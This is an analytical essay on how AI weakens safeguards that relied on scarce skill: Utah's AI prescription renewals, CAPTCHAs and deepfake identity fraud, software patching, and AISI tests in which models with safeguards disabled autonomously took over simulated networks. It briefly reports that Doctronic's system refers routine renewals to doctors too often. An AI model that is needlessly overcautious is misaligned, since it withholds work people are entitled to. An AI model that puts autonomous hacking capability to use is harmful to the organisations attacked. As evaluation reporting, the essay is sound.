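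The Illinois law does not cover self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that people talk to about their troubles probably falls outside the law, while a product designed and tested as treatment falls under it. That could push people towards the general-purpose chatbot, which is the less careful option. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that depression symptoms fell further among users of a purpose-built therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is better evidence for supervised use than for selling the chatbot on its own.

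### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI perform an act that the law reserves for licensed people. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has offered to renew prescriptions through an AI system for $4. Utah allowed this through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials waive certain state laws while a company tests a product. The system may renew about 190 medicines, excluding controlled substances, and may not start a new treatment.

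The rollout resembles a doctor's supervised training more than an exam. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they have gone out. The system then works on its own and passes a request to a clinician when its rules require it. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, reviewers still check a random sample of about 10%.

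Doctors complained that they had no say. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that officials should suspend the programme and redesign it to be safer and to produce usable long-term data.

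The dispute is largely about which records the AI system can access. It checks a national pharmacy database, which lists the drugs a patient has received but not blood tests or a doctor's notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The office nevertheless decided against making access to records compulsory, arguing that human clinicians also often renew prescriptions with little information, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. Under the option the office recommended, Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and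 record the reason if they decline.

The argument about access is strong, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills is also at risk. The memorandum is less convincing on safety. It says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later it proposes that patients have recent laboratory results on file for certain blood thinners and a diuretic that are on the list. It also recommended removing a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list, and the state did so.

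Doctronic says that its system agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and that no patient came to harm. According to figures KUER published in October, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, the system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the system and had safety concerns. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, thinks the system has been too cautious and often refers uncontroversial decisions to doctors, which is consistent with the low completion rate. The 13 cases are few, but review before dispensing can catch mistakes of this kind, and the later phases remove that review.

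Agreement with a doctor is also an imperfect measure of safety. If neither the reviewer nor the AI system has seen a worrying blood test, they can agree on a renewal that harms the patient. Only following up with patients would reveal the harm. After about three months, the state's AI office said on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results.

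A licence also makes somebody answerable. A doctor who renews the wrong drug can face a licensing board and a malpractice claim. In May the AI office said Doctronic should delete a clause stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and should not apply a damages cap that could be as low as $200. A State of Utah presentation lists clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements. But according to Nonalgorithmic, a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still found terms that denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance.

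In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of the 190 medicines low-risk but warns about "scope creep". Utah had by then approved a second company to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In the autumn the state went beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because mistakes are rarely serious. The legal position is less secure because a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and it is unclear whether the app needs approval from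 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which said in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for medical AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI and attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' fears for their incomes. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who does not oppose AI prescribing, told Perrone that it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors and that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. The only paper on Doctronic's technology at the time was the company's own study of 500 online consultations, which tested diagnosis rather than renewals.

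A licence for software would need different rules from a doctor's. A doctor's dangerous habit affects that doctor's patients, and a board can suspend the doctor without disrupting care for other doctors' patients. The same fault in a widely used AI system would affect patients in every state where it operates. A regulator could correct it everywhere at once, but suspending the system in the meantime would leave all its patients without their usual way to renew a prescription.

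## Checks that a person is real and is who they claim to be

An exam body has to know that the person taking the exam is the registered candidate, and a DNA supplier has to know that its customer exists. Websites, banks and employers have the same problem with people they may never meet. Websites often start with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that relies on machines being unable to do what people find easy. Staff trust a familiar voice or a face on a video call, which relies on convincing imitations being rare. Banks also ask for a passport or driving licence, on the assumption that forging one takes skill and equipment.

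### From distorted letters to tracking cookies

Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University coined the word CAPTCHA around 2000. They were unusually open about basing the test on a problem that AI could not yet solve, and pointed out that if a program ever passed, it would at least be an advance in AI.

Programs learned to read distorted text first. In 2011 researchers at Stanford broke 13 of 15 text schemes from popular websites. They counted a scheme as broken if their software solved at least 1% of its puzzles, since a program can easily try again. Three years later Google said its software read the hardest distorted text almost perfectly.

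Many websites then switched to image tasks, such as picking out traffic lights or buses. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of Google's reCAPTCHA service, cites two programs that solved 70.8% and 85% of these tasks. People in an earlier study solved 81%, at about the same speed. The software in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) passed every time, though it often had to solve several puzzles in a row.

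Puzzles that require dragging, ordering or rearranging things stayed hard for AI for longer. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and AI models on 20 modern kinds of puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best model solved 40%. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, and the best model averaged 90%.

| Published | Puzzle | Best machine result |
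|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Distorted text | 99.8% |
| 2023 | Choosing images (earlier programs) | 85% |
| 2024 | Choosing images | 100% |
| 2025 | 20 modern kinds | 40% |
| 2026 | 10 modern kinds | 90% |
| 2026 | 8 of those 10, with behaviour judged too | 45% |

The puzzles differ from row to row, so the rise from 40% to 90% is only a rough guide to progress. The last two rows are easier to compare. Song and colleagues repeated eight of their puzzles with an extra rule requiring the clicks and drags leading to the answer to look right too. The model that had done best without the rule fell from 88% to 23.8%, and a different model scored highest, at 45%. These checks were a simplified stand-in for commercial bot detection. Developers have released stronger models since, so scores will probably rise above 45%. Websites cannot simply make the puzzles harder, because people already fail about one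 in 15.

Commercial services moved towards judging the visitor years ago. According to *Dazed & Confused*, Google's risk assessment relies mainly on tracking cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a browser. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* found that a browser with a real user's history had to solve a median of two puzzles, compared with five for a browser without any history. Puzzles have become a fallback for visitors Google does not recognise, so people who delete cookies to protect their privacy get more puzzles.

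*Dazed & Confused* calls the tick-box CAPTCHA "a complete vulnerability disguised as a security tool", which is too strong if the only aim is to make bulk abuse more expensive. Commercial services have sold human puzzle-solving for around a dollar per thousand puzzles for well over a decade, so in practice a CAPTCHA has worked as a tiny fee. It is a poor way to establish that a visitor is human, and some website operators no longer want to know that, since an AI agent may be buying a train ticket for a real customer.

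### Faked documents, faces and voices

A border officer can feel a passport's paper and tilt the page to see the hologram. A bank that opens accounts online sees only a picture of the passport, which a forger can make without special paper or ink. Remote checking had therefore made forgery much easier before AI image generators arrived. The main remaining barrier was skill at editing photographs, and the generators reduce how much of it a forger needs.

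American banks report suspected crime to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In a November alert, FinCEN (2024) wrote that since 2023 more of these reports had described suspected deepfakes, meaning realistic fake media made with AI. Many involved altered or invented identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts this way and used them to launder money from other frauds. Banks often found the fakes only when they rechecked the account-opening documents.

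The alert gives no count, so it is evidence of a trend but not of its size. The banks only suspected AI use, and some of the increase may come from staff learning to look for it. FinCEN asked banks to put a standard keyword in future reports, which should make counting easier.

AI's role is clearest in a fraud against Arup, a British engineering and design firm. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious until a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that the employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

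In a Hong Kong fraud, everyone on a video call except the victim was fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, so the fraud did not need an imitation good enough to hold a conversation. It worked because the company's controls let someone send a large sum based on a video call. Such cases were also rare at the time. In 2024, the city's security chief counted three since the previous year (The Standard, *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*).

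North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs, mostly in information technology. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) says that North Korea has reportedly sent out thousands of these workers to raise money for its weapons programme, and that complaints from the public identified dozens of companies that had hired them. Some of the workers also stole company data. The FBI describes job interviews in which the applicant may have used a faked voice.

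AI seems to have played a supporting part in the best-documented cases. KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff in security, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews. The applicant had sent in a photo altered with AI, but passed the background check by using a real American's stolen identity. In 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She helped mainly by supplying stolen identities and by keeping the companies' laptops at her house, so that the workers appeared to be in the United States.

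### What the loss figures measure

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 victim complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its latest annual figures, published in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts losses from all complaints at $21 billion, so complaints that mentioned AI made up about 4% of the total.

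| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

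The AI figures could be too high or too low. IC3 applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, which would presumably include one from a victim who lost money to a fake company that promised to trade shares with AI. But many victims never find out that software wrote the messages they received, as the FBI points out about investment scams. IC3 does not show earlier years for the label, so the figures don't measure growth.

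Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI total, and much of it involves strangers who win a victim's trust over weeks or celebrities who appear to endorse a scheme. Losses from imitating somebody the victim knows look much smaller. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for $30 million, only slightly more than Arup lost in one week. "Distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm from employment fraud, because the FBI thinks the usual aim is access to the company's network.

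### NIST's new rules for proving identity

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out how US federal agencies, and companies that follow the standard, should check identity. According to NIST (2025), the revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments. Part of the response to deepfakes came late in that process. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told FedScoop that earlier drafts covered a person wearing a mask or holding up a photo, but not forged video inserted into the connection.

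Under the final version, any service that checks identity remotely must examine images for forgery and for signs that they did not come from a genuine camera. It must also tell its clients how often its software misses known fakes, and it may no longer accept answers to personal questions, such as a previous address, as proof of identity. NIST admits that every kind of remote check remains vulnerable in some way and that the new measures will not stop every attack.

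The highest of NIST's three assurance levels requires the applicant to visit a site where the service controls the room and the equipment. A trained agent must deal with the applicant directly, but may do so by video from elsewhere. Applicants cannot use their own phones or computers, which the service cannot inspect.

The new rules allow high error rates in software that inspects documents. It may accept up to one in ten forgeries and reject up to one in ten genuine documents. Among a million honest applicants, up to 100,000 could be wrongly rejected. Services must also check the details against official or other reliable records and link the document to the applicant, so a forgery that passes inspection can still be caught later. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara, a certification body, has added criteria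 for detecting inserted video, so outside assessors can now check compliance with the new rules.

Wrongful rejections most affect people who already have trouble with official systems. NIST lists people without the right documents, disabled and older people, homeless people and victims of identity theft among those who may need help. It recommends "trusted referees", trained staff who can consider unusual cases, and lets services accept someone who vouches for the applicant. Face-matching software must perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. If it wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall, the limit for any group is 0.75%. Services must get explicit consent before they collect facial images or fingerprints for matching, and publish how long they keep them. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to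 Combat Modern Threats*, Galluzzo said that security and fraud prevention compete with access and ease of use. Referees cost money and are only recommended, so access will depend on what each service is willing to pay for.

### Checks that do not depend on appearances

Checking a cryptographic credential means verifying a digital signature, so even a perfect picture of a licence fails. The issuer, such as a state licensing office, uses a secret key to compute the signature from the details on the licence. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single letter of the details makes the verification fail. The holder's phone stores a second secret key. When a website sends the phone a random number, the phone signs it with this key, which proves that the credential is on that phone and is not a copy.

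The credential still depends on the issuer having identified the right person and on the holder not lending out the phone. Chapman's clients might have passed such a check with a willing American's help. NIST deals with misidentification by requiring an attended identity check before it gives a document its highest rating.

Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, object that some digital licences could notify the issuer each time they are used, giving the state a record of the holder's movements. Supporters reply that a well-designed credential reveals less than a plastic card, because it can confirm that someone is over 18 without giving a name or address. Each side is right about some designs, so privacy depends heavily on the technical standard. People without a smartphone would still need another option.

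A cheaper check is for an employee to call the supposed sender on a number already on file before paying. The quality of the imitation then hardly matters, because the fraudster did not choose the number. Banks can make a similar check with each other. In April 2025 a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account that the FBI had already flagged in another case. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money. The FBI does not say whether that fraud involved AI, but the check would have worked either way.

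Criminals can defeat a call-back if they take over the phone number, but IC3 received only 971 complaints about such takeovers in 2025. The larger problem is that a junior employee has to question what looks like an order from the boss. A company can solve this by requiring the call for every large payment. The call also doesn't require anyone to hand over new personal data.

In-person checks exclude more people. Exam bodies have gone back to them, but most candidates sit an exam only a few times. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people who could not prove their identity online would have to visit an office instead of phoning. Advocates for older and disabled people protested, and before the change took effect the agency agreed to keep taking benefit claims by phone and require visits for claims its software flagged.

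### Proof of personhood

Some websites need only to confirm that each account belongs to a different human being. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations, proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose. An issuer would check that an applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. The holder could then prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is. The website would receive a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit, so it could limit each person to one account, but two websites could not identify a shared visitor by comparing their records of these pseudonyms.

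The best-known working scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which identifies people by scanning their irises. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete local people's data in 2025. World says that it deletes the images and keeps only a code derived from them, split among several organisations. Critics of such schemes in general also worry that whoever issues the credentials could shut people out of much of the internet. Adler and colleagues suggest having several competing issuers, and argue that without such a system websites will demand full identity documents or track visitors more closely. reCAPTCHA's reliance on cookies suggests that closer tracking has already happened.

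Having several issuers would protect people from a single gatekeeper, but anyone who registered with five of them could hold five credentials. The limit on accounts would be weaker, though still far stricter than no limit. A credential also proves only that a person once obtained it, not that a person is using it now, and this problem is harder to solve. AI agents can already hire people for small tasks, and they could also pay people to rent out their credentials. The scheme would then rely on the price of renting a credential, which nobody can know until websites start to require one.

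## Software patching and the shortage of skilled attackers

Nearly every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take over a computer or read the data on it. Software companies fix these flaws by issuing updates, called patches, which users then have to install. Patching works when enough users install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Nobody screens attackers in this process, so it implicitly relies on a shortage of people who can quickly turn a flaw into a working attack.

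### How long a fix can take

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it to the developer privately and doesn't publish it until a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Some developers used to leave reports unanswered for months, so researchers began to set deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. If the developer issues a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so users can install it.

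Organizations often install patches according to set schedules and deadlines. Microsoft has released most of its security fixes once a month since 2003, which lets companies plan their testing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are already using, and its 2021 directive made two weeks the normal limit for recent flaws. Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate, which many government suppliers need, allows 14 days to fix serious flaws.

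Attackers learn from a public fix that a flaw exists, and skilled ones can study the fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Leaving a serious flaw open for two more weeks is a tolerable risk only if few attackers can do this within two days.

The WannaCry attackers of May 2017 did not need the skill to write their own exploit, because they used code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments identified them as North Korean. Microsoft had issued a fix 59 days before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

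Attackers were exploiting flaws faster even before AI could do much of the work. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average gap between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five in 2023. That average leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks, so it overstates how quickly a typical flaw becomes dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

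A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose 10,000 servers have a flaw, and each week their owners patch half of those still unpatched. The table gives the number still vulnerable when the first working attack appears, both at this rate and if owners patch twice as fast.

| First attack appears after | Unpatched, halving every week | Unpatched, halving every 3.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 625 | 39 |
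| 7 days | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 day | 9,057 | 8,203 |

Doubling the speed of patching cuts the number of exposed servers by a factor of 16 if attackers need four weeks to prepare an attack, but by only 9% if they need a day. To get back to 625 exposed servers by the end of the first day, owners would have to halve the number every six hours. Few organisations could do that by hand, so most would need automatic updates or a way to fix their most important systems before the public announcement.

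### Controlled tests of AI attackers

The best evidence that AI is weakening the skill barrier comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which lets models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

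That first network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refers to a faster run. The models received a goal but no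 instructions, and reached it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts, but attempts on real companies would be less likely to succeed because the test was easier than a real attack. The test network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had to switch off one standard defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models better access at the start than the designers intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

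The lack of security staff is probably the test's biggest limitation, since a 15-hour attack gives a competent team many chances to notice. Some of the other conditions could have made the result too low. AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the models' performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test provides little evidence about uplift for beginners.

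AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse in hacking, so the public version is harder to misuse than the one it tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user can ask again, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

A second set of tests found a smaller but still substantial advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges, so it has not made skilled attackers plentiful in every specialty.

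### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to know about a flaw and be able to exploit it, and AI may not have helped equally with both. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. For patching, the jump in exploitation is more worrying, because every public fix already points attackers to a flaw.

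The evidence on discovery has grown since that review came out in June. New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious flaws. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports similar progress on internet-connected devices. In November, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

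These counts of fixes are hard to relate to Epoch AI's question, because developers may be finding more flaws partly by looking harder, and the counts treat trivial and dangerous flaws alike. Still, a gain in finding flaws, which was unclear in June, looks fairly likely by the end of the year.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Reports of real attacks are weaker evidence than the tests, because investigators often have to guess whether AI was involved. But the reports cover real networks with real defenders, which the tests leave out.

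On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors, but it did not publish a count. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking software, originally made for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is an increase from under seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Some reports may describe the same attack, because one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file, but a nearly eightfold rise is too large to dismiss as duplicate reporting.

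American officials have been less specific. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice issued on December 5, warns of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new official term for AI.) Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The notice is good evidence that officials are worried, but outsiders can't judge the scale of the attacks from it.

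The NCSC attributes the rise to attacks becoming faster and cheaper. It wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Automated attackers search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Within minutes, they find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy, which for now makes them easier to detect.

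A week later, on the day of AISI's result, the agency seemed much more alarmed. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation. This is compatible with the earlier statement, which described what criminals did with the tools they had, not what the best models can do with their safeguards off. Openly published models are only months behind, and criminals will probably get comparable capabilities once those models catch up.

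The phrase "nothing new" can also be falsely reassuring. Many organisations survived with weak security because attackers had limited time and better targets. A small firm with an old unpatched server was relying on that shortage of attackers' time, whether or not anyone there knew it. Cheap automation removes this protection without any new technique.

### The PHP emergency

The clearest case of AI changing the timetable is PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had noticed several flaws in 2024, but the flaws stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. David (2026), in *Check Your PHP Version*, reports that AI-assisted research in August 2026 showed how serious the flaws were. Two of them would let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

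The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, fixed the flaws on October 21, within the usual 90 days. The largest web hosting companies received the fixes in confidence before the announcement, so they could protect a large share of websites first. But word leaked early, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first observed attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, describes many warnings in the news and on social media once the fixes came out, and a rushed worldwide response.

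The feared mass attacks had not appeared by the end of October. In *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reports millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by October 22. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, published the next day, Greig (2026) reports that dozens of experts knew of no successful attack and that most publicly available attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

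That changed within days, though on a small scale. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that CISA had confirmed exploitation but its extent was unclear. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) then described 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries, and linked the attackers to China.

Whittaker credits both the secrecy and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. The two are hard to separate because the big hosting companies had already patched by the time most attackers tried. The alarm presumably also made many smaller owners install the fix sooner, so the lack of a disaster is poor evidence that they overreacted.

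The case offers mixed evidence on whether AI lowers the skill barrier. AI helped turn flaws that experts had dismissed as harmless into an emergency, which supports Epoch AI's view that models have advanced most at exploitation. But in the first week after the flaws became public, the many attackers who presumably also had AI mostly failed to exploit them. The known successes seem to have come from a capable group, as one would expect if skill still matters.

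### Letting defenders go first

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme extends coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is reported privately so it can be fixed before it is made public, to a model that can find and exploit flaws.

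The head start lasted two months. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The US government then briefly forced the new model offline through export controls. Two months is enough for a large company to fix many flaws in its own software, but not for all its customers to install the fixes. Organisations outside the programme depended on others to pass on the fixes, and a small company that writes its own software may have received none.

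The alternative, giving attackers and defenders the model on the same day, would have been worse for almost everyone except attackers. Restricted release is also vulnerable to rivals, who may publish an equivalent model at any time. The programme's effect depends on which flaws its members fixed and whether attackers would have found them, and no outsider has measured that.

### Shorter deadlines

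Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send more information within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also deal with flaws without delay and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

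The 24-hour rule speeds up warnings but not fixes, and it applies only after an attack has begun, so it would not have covered the PHP flaws when researchers first reported them. Dozens of security specialists objected to an early draft of the law in 2023 because a government collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final law lets authorities delay sharing a report for security reasons, which reduces that risk but means others are warned later.

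Britain is moving in the same direction. In an open letter, ministers told business leaders to plan for AI capabilities to grow rapidly over the next year. They also pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, which would strengthen protection for services such as hospitals and energy. In the United States, CISA can already set deadlines much shorter than two weeks. In July 2025, it gave federal agencies one day to fix a flaw in some widely used remote-access equipment.

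Faster patching leaves companies less time to test updates, which raises the risk of outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Some organizations also can't install updates right away. A hospital cannot restart its scanners whenever a patch arrives, and a factory may have only one maintenance shutdown a year. A one-day deadline is unrealistic for such places, and it would make more sense to disconnect the vulnerable system from the internet until staff can fix it.

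In its December advice, the FBI relies less on patching in time. It recommends that organisations automate the first response to an intrusion, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and let staff review the decision afterwards. Automation will sometimes lock out an innocent employee, but that is easier to undo than data theft.

### Using AI to find and fix flaws

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and defenders also have the source code, permission to test and no need to hide. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, suggests using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Developers can also use AI to find and remove flaws before they release a program, so attackers never get the chance to exploit those flaws.

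In the short term, though, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to write a fix that breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. A US government competition in August 2025 gave an early sign of this difference, when the finalists' AI systems found 54 planted flaws but fixed only 43 of them. Models have since improved a great deal at both tasks.

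Patching is also limited by the number of people available to do it. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, and that large technology companies do not pay their share for software they depend on. AI-written reports could add to the backlog unless they include a tested fix. Funding maintainers would probably do more for security here than another model that finds flaws.

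Old equipment is even harder to patch. Automatic updates can bring a phone or browser up to date within days, but many cameras, routers and industrial controllers never receive any. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the owner can do little except disconnect or replace the device, even if defenders find the flaw before attackers do.

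## How regulators respond when a barrier falls

A government can redesign banknotes that are being counterfeited, just as a software company can fix software that is under attack. Counterfeiting is the best-documented older case of machines replacing a rare skill, with decades of official figures on what happened afterward.

### Banknotes after the colour copier

For hundreds of years, making a convincing fake banknote took an engraver's skill and costly equipment. Most counterfeiters worked in organised groups, which gave police many chances to find them. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, dates the change to the 1980s, when copiers and desktop computers made it possible to imitate the look of a note without engraving. An image-processing system for graphic artists cost about $1 million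 in 1981. By 2007, a far more capable one cost less than $2,000, including the computer.

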